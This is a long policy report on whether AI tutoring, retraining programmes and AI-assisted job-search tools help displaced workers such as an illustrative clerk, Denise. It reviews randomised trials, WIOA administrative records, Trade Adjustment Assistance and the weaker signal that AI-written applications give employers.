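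AIR's *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 2,543 learners in 134 cohorts. Those with access to the tutor were 25% more likely to earn a CompTIA certificate within a month of finishing the course. This is a relative increase, so if 40 of every 100 learners would otherwise have earned the certificate in that time, about 50 would with the tutor. Access didn't change how many people completed the course or earned further certificates.

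Managers at AIR and Per Scholas report in Work Shift's *What We Got Wrong and Right About Bringing AI Into Workforce Training* that nearly half the learners never opened the tutor. They say that learners weren't hostile to it but preferred study tools they already knew. So the engagement problem affects adults who have chosen a course and want the job at the end of it, as well as schoolchildren.

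Learners who used the tutor opened it about six times, for an average of 22 minutes each time, or a little over two hours in total. If only those learners benefited, the 10 extra certificates in the example came from just over 50 people. That is a large effect for two hours' practice, but it is believable because the tutor prepares learners for one particular kind of exam question, in which they have to solve a realistic problem. The main result covers only the first month after the course, so some people who would have passed eventually may have taken the exam earlier because of the tutor. An earlier certificate is still useful to someone living on savings.

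No completed trial of an AI tutor appears to have reported effects on adults' jobs or pay. AIR expected employment and earnings results for the Per Scholas tutor in May 2026, but does not seem to have published them. Its next study there, on job-search tools, is due to end in 2028 (AIR, 2026). For now, the case that tutoring helps people find work depends on the value of the certificate. AIR's *Boosting Readiness for Tech Careers with Intelligent Tutoring* reports that Per Scholas graduates with an exam-based certificate are about 72% more likely to find a job within four months than those with none. People who pass exams also tend to be better prepared in other ways, so multiplying this figure by the tutor's effect on certification would exaggerate its effect on employment. Per Scholas's training has raised earnings, but that result is for the whole course, which includes contact with employers,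 and most of the evidence predates the tutor.

### The GED provider's figures

People who left high school without a diploma can take the GED, a set of tests for an equivalent credential. GED Testing Service, which runs the tests, added an AI maths tutor to its mobile app in July 2025. BriefGlance's *AI Tutors Boost GED Pass Rates, Tackling Adult Education's Biggest Hurdles* (2026) repeats the company's own figures. Learners who used the AI features scored 3 percentage points higher on their first attempt, and pass rates on later attempts were up to 5 points higher for those who kept using them. More than 18,000 people had tried the tutor, for about 11 minutes per session.

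These figures are weak evidence of the tutor's effect, despite the article's claim of a direct link. The company describes no random assignment, and people who open a maths tutor on their phone are probably studying more in other ways too. The company also reports that nearly 60% of people who create an account on its website make no measurable progress towards a test within a year. That figure may be more useful, because a tutor inside the app can't do much for people who have stopped opening it.

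### Time and money for study

For a displaced worker, a tutor built into a course looks more promising than one she has to find and keep using on her own. The course gives her set hours, classmates and an instructor who will notice if she stops coming. Per Scholas reports a similar lesson, and its pilots of an AI career coach compared optional use with a version built into the curriculum. Encouragement alone may not be enough. In Robinson and colleagues' study, helpers encouraged the children, but the tutor still went largely unused.

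Most of these trials fix study time and measure how much people learn. Denise would care more about how many weeks she needs before an employer will hire her. If she could earn $600 a week in a job she doesn't much want, each week of full-time study costs her $600 in lost pay, so a tutor that let her finish two weeks sooner would be worth $1,200 to her. Cheaper tuition would save her little if her course is free, as it is at Per Scholas, and 40 hours of AI tutoring at 7 cents an hour would cost less than $3. Apart from the Per Scholas result on certificates within a month, these trials offer little evidence on whether AI tutoring can shorten training.

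## Trials and records of worker retraining

An AI tutor that shortens a course helps a displaced worker only if the course leads to a job, and most of the evidence on whether courses do so predates AI. Governments and charities have trained jobseekers for decades, and researchers have often assigned places by lottery. In August 2026 the independent researcher David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed these trials in *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*.

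### What the average programme achieves

Roodman and Massenkoff pooled the estimates from 56 randomised US studies in a meta-analysis. Work Shift reports that the courses studied took six months on average and mostly prepared young or low-income jobseekers for work such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. The meta-analysis excluded apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational courses in high schools. Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, extracted the details and results of each study.

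Offering people a place on a programme raised their employment rate by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year on average, according to Anthropic. Each place cost about $13,000. Work Shift gives slightly lower averages of about 2 points and $800. The difference may be partly due to when researchers measured the effect. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), a machine-written article about the review, reports gains of 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five for programmes that mainly provide training.

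By Anthropic's figures, a million training offers would put 20,000 to 30,000 more people in work and cost about $13 billion, or $430,000 to $650,000 for each additional worker. This measure is harsh on the programmes because it leaves out the better pay that some people get who would have found work anyway. But those gains can't be large on average. If 25 more people in every 1,000 have jobs, and each earns $30,000 a year, they account for $750 of the average $1,000 earnings gain.

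If the government had offered a place to each of the 7.4 million Americans displaced from 2023 to 2025, then at the same rates 148,000 to 222,000 more of them would be working, for about $96 billion. Roodman and Massenkoff doubt that current programmes could cope with mass displacement by AI, and write that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

Anthropic also reports that the government recovers more than half of its spending through extra tax and lower benefit payments, and that the programmes roughly break even overall. Whether they break even depends on how long the gains last. The Stochastic Parrot puts the discounted gain in lifetime earnings from ordinary training programmes at $14,146. At a 3% discount rate, a gain of $1,000 a year would have to last about 19 years to be worth that much. Few trials follow people for that long, and the employment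 gain already seems smaller after the second year.

The average also includes programmes that failed. An evaluation of Job Corps, a large federal programme for young people, found essentially no effect, though results for young people may not apply to Denise, who is 45. Training under the Workforce Investment Act, the predecessor of WIOA, raised employment and earnings for low-income adults over three years. The evidence that it helped laid-off workers is much weaker, possibly because they had better jobs to begin with. A nursing aide's job can raise the income of someone who has hardly worked but pay less than Denise's old job.

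### Why a few programmes do several times better

A sector programme is job training designed with employers in one high-demand industry, usually with screening and job placement. The best have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, according to Work Shift. Sector programmes add $60,319 to lifetime earnings, more than four times as much as ordinary training, according to The Stochastic Parrot's figures.

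Roodman and Massenkoff single out Per Scholas, Year Up and Project QUEST, a Texas programme. Year Up's original programme prepares disadvantaged city residents aged 18 to 24 for work in fields such as IT and financial services, partly through internships. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation that grades social programmes, gives this programme its highest rating, which requires large, lasting effects confirmed in more than one trial or site. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* reaches a similar conclusion about Year Up and Project QUEST, and finds sector training cost-effective over time.

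Sector programmes differ from ordinary ones in how they raise earnings. J-PAL finds that they do so mainly by getting more people into higher-wage jobs, with little change in how many people work or for how many hours. Denise would probably find some job without help, so a programme that leads to higher-paid work is closer to what she needs.

A sector programme usually begins with the provider asking local firms which jobs they struggle to fill and what a new recruit must be able to do. The provider then tests applicants for basic skills and motivation. Those who get in learn the occupation, often in six months or less, and work towards a certificate that the industry recognises. They also practise interviews and workplace habits, and may get help with problems such as transport. Staff then introduce graduates to employers, and often stay in touch with both after the hire.

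Graduates benefit from the provider's reputation as well as from the certificate, because a firm that has hired good technicians from Per Scholas has a reason to interview more people it trained. Firms could run such courses themselves, but a trainee with a certificate that other employers recognize can leave for a rival, so each firm has an incentive to let other firms pay for the training.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2020) examines WorkAdvance, which tested sector programmes at four providers by random assignment. The providers spent between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant in the prices of the time, so spending alone does not explain why some got better results. Earnings gains closely followed the providers' experience with sector training and how far they had fitted their services to employers' demand. Per Scholas, the most experienced, had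 large and consistent effects. At some sites, people who enrolled later were more likely to get a fully working programme, which suggests that providers were still learning.

### One applicant in five

Per Scholas and three other programmes admit about one applicant in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Random assignment largely rules out the possibility that the extra $5,000 or more comes from picking people who would have succeeded anyway. Providers screen applicants before the lottery, so the people who lose it have also passed the screening and are as capable and motivated as the winners.

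Screening may still limit who can gain. The trials measured the effect only on people who passed, so nobody knows how much the same course would help the other four in five. Some of them may need several months of reading or maths before they could follow the lessons. If employers trust graduates partly because the provider is selective, a provider that admitted everyone could also lose the relationships that lead to jobs.

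The large gains per trainee are much smaller when averaged over everyone who applies. If 100 people apply, 20 get in, and each of the 20 earns $5,000 a year more, the average gain per applicant is $1,000 a year. That is no better than the average gain per offer in ordinary programmes. The programme is still much better value for money because it spends money on only 20 people, but it doesn't help the other 80.

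Whether the gains go to people who are already ahead depends on whom you compare them with. Sector programmes mostly recruit low-income people, so their graduates are behind the average worker even if they are ahead of the applicants who didn't get in. Among people without degrees, though, admissions screening favours those with stronger basic skills and probably those with steadier lives. AI tutoring showed a similar pattern in Sierra Leone, where pupils who were already good at maths learned most.

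Denise might do well in a screen for basic skills and motivation. She is too old for Year Up's original programme, but Per Scholas trains adults. A displaced warehouse worker who struggles with written English would have a harder time. An AI tutor might help some applicants who narrowly miss the entry standard to pass on a second attempt. This would widen access without lowering the standard, but it is untested.

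### Copying a successful programme

The small average effects would matter less if the best programmes could grow a hundredfold, but Anthropic reports that attempts to replicate sector programmes have often failed. The starkest case in The Stochastic Parrot's account is the Center for Employment Training in California, whose model failed at all 14 sites that tried to reproduce it. A new site can copy the timetable and teaching materials in a week, but Roodman and Massenkoff think it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to follow local demand for skills.

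Year Up's results give some reason for optimism. Its effects held up across the trial's sites and across different groups of participants, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews policy trials. Per Scholas has also succeeded in more than one trial. An organisation may be able to open another branch more easily than an outsider can copy its programme, because the branch inherits experienced staff and sometimes relationships with national employers. This explanation fits the cases here, but there are few of them, and the best providers may also have chosen favourable cities for their branches.

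AEI, a think tank, argues that small programmes can give people close personal support, and that just enlarging them may make them fail. It wants community colleges and public training agencies to learn the approach from clear models, which requires careful planning and strong local leaders. *What Works at Scale?* adds that most of the programmes in recent trials are small, draw on unrepresentative participants and operate in the largest cities. The evidence is therefore weakest for workers such as a displaced clerk in a small town, where a single industry may not have enough vacancies to fill a course.

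Roodman and Massenkoff recommend rapidly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers before any crisis, and measuring the results. They warn that these programmes don't suit skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to recover their old incomes. An experienced accountant who lost her job to AI, for example, would gain little from six months of training for an IT help desk job.

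### Trainees in the public system

Most Americans who get publicly funded retraining get it through WIOA, and its records cover far more trainees than the trials do. But people choose whether to ask for training, and caseworkers at public job centres decide who gets it, so training is not assigned at random.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, analysed 1.9 million WIOA training spells from 2012 to 2024. They compared each trainee's earnings with those of a similar person who had sought help at the same kind of centre but received only job-search assistance. Among trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI, the return to training rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. Trainees from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout.

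Denise's old occupation is common among the trainees. The Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), based on an interview with Karen Ni, one of the economists, lists customer service, cashier and office clerk among their common exposed jobs. Most of the increase in returns came from people moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from the growth of courses that teach skills AI complements. This agrees with the economic models in which displaced office workers gain most by leaving office work.

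Many accounts of this research still use the first draft, from August 2025. In that draft, Hyman and colleagues covered 1.6 million spells up to 2023 and reported an average return of $1,470 a quarter for trainees from exposed occupations, about 25% less than for trainees from less exposed ones. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work, meaning jobs whose tasks AI could largely do, gained about $1,040, which was 29% less than exposed workers who pursued more general skills. The revised abstracts drop the 29% gap from the main findings and report how returns changed over time.

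In both versions, moving away from exposed work tends to pay, and moving towards it can pay for some people. The economists call an occupation "AI-retrainable" if its workers earn more after moving to more AI-intensive jobs. The draft put the share of such occupations at 25 to 40%, while the revision describes it only as large. Neither version supports a general rule that displaced workers should avoid AI-related training, and the old 29% figure is a poor basis for one.

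### Why the records look better than the trials

A return of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, about twelve times the average in the randomised trials. Part of the gap may arise because the trials measure the effect of being offered training, while Hyman and colleagues count only people who trained. But if half the people offered a place took it up, a gain of $1,000 a year per offer would be $2,000 per trainee, and most of the gap would still be unexplained.

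Selection bias is one likely cause. A caseworker choosing between two laid-off clerks of the same age, schooling and past pay may give the training place to the one who has already phoned three colleges. That clerk would probably have done better even without the course, but the records don't show her determination.

Hyman and colleagues argue that approval also depends partly on chance, because a strict caseworker may refuse someone a lenient one would have approved, for reasons unrelated to that person's prospects. But the records don't identify the caseworker, so the economists can't isolate this chance element. Matching does deal with the fall in earnings that people often suffer just before they seek training. Pay tends to recover somewhat anyway, and comparing trainees with people who had a similar fall keeps the recovery from looking like an effect of the course.

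The economists had to discard most of the draft's data. Only 22% of training spells had usable occupation codes, because local boards decide whether to report them. The final sample contained 108,215 trainees, or about 6% of all spells. People with missing codes looked similar in other respects, which is reassuring. But the economists included only people with earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three quarters after it. If Denise had no wages in any one of those quarters, she would not be in the sample.

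This restriction could bias the result in either direction. It leaves out trainees who never found work, which makes the programme look better, but it also leaves out people in the comparison group who never did. If training helped some weaker candidates into low-paid jobs, including them would lower the trainees' average pay even though the programme had helped them. The records are therefore better evidence of how well re-employed trainees are paid than of whether training gets people re-employed.

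In the draft, the positive returns came mainly from the most recent years, when employers had the most trouble filling vacancies. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate is a more valuable signal at such times, since firms consider applicants they would usually pass over. Generative AI also spread during these years, but the tight labour market could have raised returns without it.

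If they are right, training works best when labour markets are strong. A wave of layoffs caused by AI would weaken the labour market, leaving many applicants for each job and letting employers insist on a degree. However, an older meta-analysis of more than 200 evaluations suggests that training has larger effects when labour markets are weak. The disagreement is unresolved, but the $3,000 figure is probably a poor guide to what training would achieve after mass layoffs.

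### Job centres and automatable work

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, by Julian Jacobs and Jordan Canedy, uses a wider set of WIOA records, covering about 23 million completed periods of participation from 2017 onwards. Only about 5% of participants received any training. The rest mostly got help with their job search, so the results describe the public system as a whole more than retraining itself.

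Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no change. Half the score depends on the change in wages. The other half depends on whether the new job involves less routine mental and manual work than the old one, since earlier waves of automation mostly took over routine tasks.

The median score was 0.01 and the average 0.05. About 45% of participants returned to the industry they had left and 27% to the same occupation. Most moved to work that was about as routine as before, so the improvements came mainly from higher pay. WIOA may have contributed little to these gains. Many people entered the programme after an unusually bad spell, and Jacobs and Canedy suspect that their wages were returning to normal. They describe WIOA as a "second chance" programme that helps vulnerable people back to a basic wage.

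Results got worse with age and varied with a person's previous occupation and the local economy. The index probably overstates the results, because it leaves out people with no recorded earnings after the programme, including those who left it for unemployment. But it also misses gains that appear later, because it covers only the first four quarters after people leave.

Training with employers did best, especially apprenticeships. Apprentices have a paid job from the first day and know that at least one employer wants the skill. But employers choose their apprentices, often from many applicants, so the higher scores partly reflect who gets an apprenticeship. Hyman and colleagues' trainees present the same problem, and Jacobs and Canedy do not match apprentices with similar people who missed out. Apprenticeships made up just 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and paid on-the-job training less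 than 10%.

The two studies of WIOA cover different people and measure different risks. Hyman and colleagues look at trainees and find large gains from moves into less exposed work. Jacobs and Canedy find few people moving out of automatable work, but they mostly describe people who never trained. A data-entry clerk who becomes a marketing assistant leaves routine work, which counts as progress on Jacobs and Canedy's index, but she may be at least as exposed to language models as before. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this and describe their work as an assessment of earlier technological change.

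### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The closest precedent for a programme for people who lose their jobs to AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which the United States set up more than 60 years ago for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. It offered training, income support during training, relocation allowances and help with job search. In principle, this meets a displaced worker's needs better than a free course does, because it also helps with living costs during training.

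Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that TAA failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help, with serious economic and political consequences. A programme can help each participant and still do little for a region if most eligible workers never join. For example, if it raises participants' earnings by $5,000 a year but reaches one eligible worker in ten, the average eligible worker gains $500 a year.

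Tying help to a cause makes this harder. TAA applicants had to be among workers whose job losses were linked to trade, and an AI version would need a similar test. Denise might pass, because her employer openly gave the calls to an AI system. Someone whose firm reorganised around several kinds of software would find it much harder to pass, and people who were never hired because a contact centre had stopped replacing those who left would get no help. Equitable Growth recommends limiting the size and damage of displacement as well as helping people afterwards.

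Roodman and Massenkoff say there is limited evidence on whether TAA worked for the people it reached. They still think the approach is worth considering for people who have demonstrably lost jobs to AI, because it gives them time to recover before one loss leads to others. Jacobs and Canedy note that the benefits of TAA's training could take years to appear.

They also cite more encouraging evidence on the programme's wage insurance, which may have raised employment quickly and total earnings over the long term. Wage insurance pays a worker part of the difference when her new job pays less than her old one. If Denise took a job that paid $200 a week less and the insurance covered half the gap, she would receive another $100 a week for as long as the scheme lasted. The payment would give her a reason to accept the job early, and she would gain experience in a new field at an income closer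 to her old one. Unlike a course, wage insurance requires no teaching, so AI could hardly make it cheaper.

### Which costs AI could cut

AI could most plausibly help retraining by cutting the cost of instruction. At Per Scholas, an AI tutor has already helped more learners earn a certificate soon after their course. Software could also mark exercises, answer questions outside class and let one instructor teach a larger group.

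AI might also help by advising people on training. People with a WIOA voucher can face more than 75,000 programmes with no comparable data on how well each performs. A chatbot could help Denise shortlist courses she could reach and afford, and complete the paperwork, but it can't tell her which course leads to jobs if nobody has collected the results. Better records would help both human and AI advisers. Most of the WIOA spells in Hyman and colleagues' draft lacked even an occupation code.

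The table below is an illustration. The $13,000 total is Anthropic's average, but its breakdown is invented, as is the assumption that AI halves the cost of instruction and advice. The table also assumes that a trainee gives up 26 weeks of work at $600 a week.

| Cost per trainee | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Advice and paperwork | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Employer ties and job placement | $2,000 | $2,000 |
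| Premises, equipment and other costs | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Programme total | $13,000 | $9,000 |
| Pay given up while training | $15,600 | $15,600 |
| Full cost | $28,600 | $24,600 |

The programme becomes 31% cheaper, but the full cost falls by only 14% because the trainee's lost pay is the largest part of it. The government keeps the $4,000 saving unless it uses the money to help trainees. Cutting six weeks from the course would save the trainee another $3,600.

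Retraining can leave people financially worse off for years after they enrol. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) followed unemployed people in Ohio who went to college. They earned less than similar people for about two years, then about 6% more in years three and four. For someone who would otherwise earn $30,000 a year, that gain is $1,800 a year, so making up for the early loss could take many years. People with no savings may not be able to wait that long. An AI tutor that lets people study in the evenings might allow some of them to work while they retrain.

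If cheaper teaching cut the cost of each offer from $13,000 to $9,000, the government could make about 1.44 million offers with $13 billion instead of one million. If the effects stayed the same, 29,000 to 43,000 more people would be in work, rather than 20,000 to 30,000, and total earnings would rise by about $1.4 billion a year instead of $1 billion. If the original million offers produced the $5,000 gains of the better sector programmes, earnings would rise by $5 billion. On these numbers, learning how to reproduce those programmes' ties to employers would be worth far more than halving the cost of teaching.

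AI may help training providers a little in building ties with employers, for instance by scanning job advertisements for skills in short supply. But firms become willing to interview a provider's graduates because earlier hires worked out, and that takes time however good the software is. A provider that used AI to double its intake might even strain those relationships if its partner firms had no more jobs to fill.

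AI also can't make up for a lack of vacancies. If a town has 500 suitable openings and 2,000 displaced workers, training 500 of them may change who gets the jobs, but 1,500 will still be without one. A lottery-based trial wouldn't show this, because a winner's new job would be counted as a gain, while the person outside the trial who would otherwise have had it would go unrecorded. The problem is smaller where employers can't find qualified people, since a trained recruit fills a post that would have stayed empty. But an industry short of staff this year may be automating by the time the next group of trainees graduates.

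## Experiments in job search and hiring

Most participants in WIOA programmes get help finding a job and never take a course. Software can give this help to thousands of people at little extra cost, and it might be enough for someone who has the skills for another occupation but doesn't know it, or can't get employers to notice. Public employment agencies in several countries have let economists test such tools. Because the agencies record who finds work, these trials can measure jobs and pay, which the tutoring trials mostly did not do.

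### A digital coach for 212,277 people

In 2016, the non-profit Bayes Impact launched Bob Emploi, a free French website that used data from Pôle emploi, the public employment agency. According to the registry entry for *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia 2022), people entered details such as their age, education, town and target job, and the site scored their chances and ranked the steps they should take. It might advise someone with many applications but few interviews to rework their résumé, or suggest related occupations to someone in an overcrowded one. It also sent reminders and encouragement.

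Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, report a trial with 212,277 unemployed people. In 2017, a random 56.3% of them received an invitation to a session about Bob Emploi at their local job centre, followed by three emails. About 27% of those invited opened an account or attended a session, and almost nobody in the other group did.

The encouragement only slightly changed how people searched. According to the paper's earlier version, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues' *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (2022), encouraged people used 4.7% more of the agency's own websites and were 2.4 percentage points more likely to meet their caseworker in the next six months. They felt a little better supported but a little less motivated. They didn't spend more time searching or look at a wider range of jobs.

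Over the next 18 months they were no more likely to find work. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share who had any job over that period, or a reduction of more than two days in time unemployed. If those limits apply to everyone who got the encouragement, as they seem to, the site could have raised its users' chances of finding work by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

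The trial followed people until early 2019, so it predates chatbots built on language models. A current chatbot could rewrite a user's résumé as well as recommend doing so. But Bob Emploi listed no vacancies, and Ben Dhia and colleagues conclude that coaching may need to include specific job recommendations. If they are right, a chatbot that only gives better general advice could also fail.

### Suggesting occupations and vacancies

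Tools that suggest particular occupations have done better. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) tested software that entered occupation suggestions directly into people's searches on a job platform. Long-term unemployed people who got the suggestions were more likely to find a stable job, and those who had been out of work longest gained most. In *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, people looking for work in fields with few vacancies got a message comparing their prospects there with those in suitable alternatives. In the weakest labour markets, their employment, hours and income were 5 to 6% higher after 18 months.

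*Helping Jobseekers with Recommendations Based on Skill Profiles or Past Experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) compared job suggestions based on people's past jobs with suggestions based on a test of their skills, in a trial with over 1,250 people. Both tended to help, but suggestions based on skills worked especially well for people who had little experience or had been in jobs that suited them badly. A tool that looked only at Denise's last job would mostly suggest more call centre jobs.

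In the Bob Emploi trial, 69.3% of people in the comparison group had been too optimistic about how soon they would find work. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) focuses on a large group who are too pessimistic. They underestimate their chances, expect little from searching harder and will settle for low pay. In an experiment with 52,465 French job seekers, the researchers used machine learning to predict who was a pessimist. They tested the usual suggestions of related occupations against a message designed for pessimists, which urged them to search more and aim for better-paid jobs in the occupations they already had in mind. The message included figures on what similar people earned and how long they spent searching.

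The message led people to search 0.9 more hours a week and raised the lowest wage they would accept by 1.9%. Among those who had been searching little, it raised the share who found work by 2.9 percentage points. Among those who had been willing to accept low pay, it raised the share who got a job paying more than their original minimum by 5.3 points. These employment results come from subgroups, so they are less certain than an average for everyone, but they match the economists' predictions.

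The effects of the usual suggestions depended on people's beliefs. Those with accurate or favourable beliefs applied for 11% more vacancies but were not measurably more likely to find work. Pessimists largely ignored the suggested occupations, but they sent more unsolicited applications and found jobs more often, many of them on fixed-term contracts.

The pay message might keep displaced workers from rushing into badly paid jobs, but it could backfire if everyone received it. Crépon and colleagues cite a German trial in which information about typical wages made people hold out for higher pay and take longer to find work.

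A tool that lists vacancies also has to rank them. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that the ranking should combine how much a person would gain from a job with the chance that an application succeeds. Here are three invented vacancies for Denise, with the gain from each measured against continuing her search.

| Vacancy | Gain per week if hired | Chance of being hired | Gain × chance |
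|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supervisor | $300 | 1% | $3 |
| Hospital patient-services desk | $150 | 6% | $9 |
| Supermarket cashier | $20 | 30% | $6 |

Ranking jobs only by what she wants would put the supervisor's job first, ranking them only by her chances of being hired would put the cashier's job first, and combining the two puts the hospital job first. Bied and colleagues' full formula also accounts for the effort of applying and how much rejection hurts.

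In two experiments with the French employment agency, people responded better to lists that combined both kinds of information. In the second, the researchers' approximation of the ideal ranking drew far more clicks and applications than the agency's existing systems. A ranking based only on predictions of which vacancies people would apply for did nearly as well. Neither experiment tested whether any of the rankings got more people into work.

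All these tools depend on the job seeker reading the advice. Staff can instead use an algorithm on someone's behalf, as Swiss officials did when deciding where to settle refugees. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) covers 2,000 cases, some of them families, with three years of employment records for each. A job centre could similarly give caseworkers a ranked list to discuss with Denise, although a caseworker can't place her in a job as an official can place a refugee in a region.

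### Former job seekers as guides

A successful recent trial used software only to introduce people to each other. For *Online Buddies for Job Seekers* (2026), De Koning, Muller and colleagues worked with the Dutch employment agency on a website where unemployed people could contact "buddies", unpaid volunteers who had recently found work in a new occupation. The job seekers, whose average age was 48, were looking for work in occupations with poor prospects, so they resemble Denise more than most people in these experiments do.

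The agency emailed about 11,000 job seekers. The 713 who were interested entered a lottery for access, and the main analysis covers the 524 of them who had no work at all at the start. Between 13 and 18 months later, about 58% of the winners had jobs, compared with 52% of the losers, and the winners earned an average of €226 more a month. Among people who had been unemployed for more than 17 weeks, the initial gain in employment was about 9 percentage points and appeared within two months.

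These results are hard to explain by conversations with buddies alone. Only 19% of the winners found a buddy, so if nobody else benefited, having a buddy would have had to raise a person's chance of having a job by more than 30 percentage points. People had almost stopped using the site after three months, long before the gain for the whole group appeared. Winners who made an account could also watch a video of people who had changed occupation, which may have helped. The agency also told the losers that it had not selected them, which may have discouraged some.

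Access may have kept people open to new kinds of work. The losers narrowed the range of occupations they were considering, while the winners did not. Among the 55 people who found jobs and answered a later survey, 86% of winners had changed occupation, compared with 65% of losers, though with so few people that difference could be due to chance. A larger trial would be worth running, since volunteers cost the agency almost nothing.

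### AI coaches still under test

A trial in Kenya tests whether a chatbot can do what a person such as a buddy does. Tabiya, a non-profit that grew out of the University of Oxford, built an AI career guide called Compass. It asks people about all their experience, including informal work such as street vending or caring for relatives, turns the answers into a list of skills, and recommends jobs and career paths. According to J-PAL's *Learning to Recommend*, Compass should especially help people without formal education.

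*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier 2026) is the registered design of a trial that randomly assigns about 4,000 young job seekers to four equal groups, which get a human mentor, the AI tool Compass, both, or neither. Half of those with Compass also have a second conversation with it about putting the recommendation into practice, which should show whether people lack information or a push to act on it. The guidance ran from June to September 2026, and Baier will measure employment and earnings six to nine months afterwards. The trial will also compare what people gain from AI and from mentors at the same cost.

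*AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Guidance, and Personalized Matching* (Baier and Meyer) describes a second trial in South Africa. The AI helps users of a national youth job platform describe their skills and build a CV, and the researchers also study what happens when people learn how much competition they face. They expected first results in January 2026 but do not seem to have published any. Mentors in Kenya doubted that AI could replace them, because young people trust someone who has lived through the same thing. Baier and Meyer add that if people search harder because a person expects to hear from them, AI may not succeed.

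Both trials involve young people starting their careers. The closest test for adults changing occupation is at Per Scholas, the provider whose technology courses have raised graduates' pay. American Institutes for Research's *Accelerating Careers Through AI* describes three tools: a résumé coach, an interview coach, and an assessment of how well a résumé fits a job description. The project compares five combinations of tools and staff support to choose one for all sites. The final report is due in summer 2028. The plan mentions employment and earnings "trends", so the study may not isolate the tools' effect on employment.

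In Canada, an AI platform called PathPilot offers similar help. *Testing Innovative AI for Career and Skills Navigation* (Noumi, 2026) reports that 73% of job seekers who answered a survey found it helpful for exploring careers and that nobody disagreed. Noumi notes that the survey doesn't measure PathPilot's effect on employment. Newcomers to Canada and people early in their careers seemed to benefit most, while specialists needed more precise information than it could give. Users and advisers found mistakes in some of the documents it wrote. Some advisers also worried that people who let AI describe their achievements would miss out on practice they need for interviews.

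Noumi recommends using the tool alongside human advisers. MDRC's *How Can AI Help Job Seekers?* (2026), a brief from a US research organisation, similarly finds an AI career coach useful for early exploration but stresses that users also need support from staff. Neither conclusion is based on a comparison of how many people found jobs with AI, with an adviser, or with both. The Kenyan trial is the first of these studies to make that comparison.

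Chatbots can also affect how committed people are to their career plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a randomised trial in which students and online volunteers reflected on their careers, either by talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o or by answering written questions alone. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed. That could be good for someone whose occupation is disappearing and bad for someone halfway through a nursing course, and the trial's main measures don't distinguish between these cases.

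### When everybody gets the same advice

Suppose 50 people apply for a job and the employer interviews five. If a tool improves Denise's application from twentieth best to fourth best, she gets an interview and someone else loses one. As with training, an ordinary trial would measure her gain but not the other person's loss. If all 50 applicants use the tool, the employer still interviews only five.

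Altmann and colleagues ran a trial in Denmark to test whether the effect of online job search advice depends on how many job seekers get it, as they explain in IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*. Unemployed people saw personal advice about either vacancies or alternative occupations on the employment agency's website, and the economists varied the share of job seekers in each area who got it. Where fewer than half got the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by more than 5%. Where more than three-quarters got it, recipients worked and earned about the same as people without it.

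Application data suggest that the advice changed which occupations people competed in. If a tool tells every displaced clerk in a town to apply to the hospital, more people compete for the hospital's jobs. An agency might reduce the problem by spreading its suggestions over more employers, or by giving advice only to the people who need it most. The trial casts doubt on whether the successful trials above would work as well at a larger scale, since most reached a small share of the people competing for the same jobs. This competition matters less where employers can't fill their vacancies.

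### What a cover letter tells an employer

Widespread use of AI can also make applications less informative. Employers can't observe how good an applicant would be at a job, so they look for signals, which are things a good applicant can produce more easily than a poor one can. The economist Michael Spence developed this theory in 1973, mainly to explain degrees, but it also fits cover letters. Suppose a job is worth three hours' effort to each of two applicants. One knows the work and needs an hour to write a letter that answers the advertisement, while the other would need five. Only the first will write one, so the letter helps the employer choose even if the job involves no writing. If software writes an equally good letter for both in ten seconds, the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

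*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people bid for short projects, matched the advertisement. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chance of winning the job as much as cutting her price by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether she would finish the job successfully. After language models arrived, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

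They then modelled the market as it was before language models and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, freelancers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers had to choose largely on price, and good freelancers tended to charge more.

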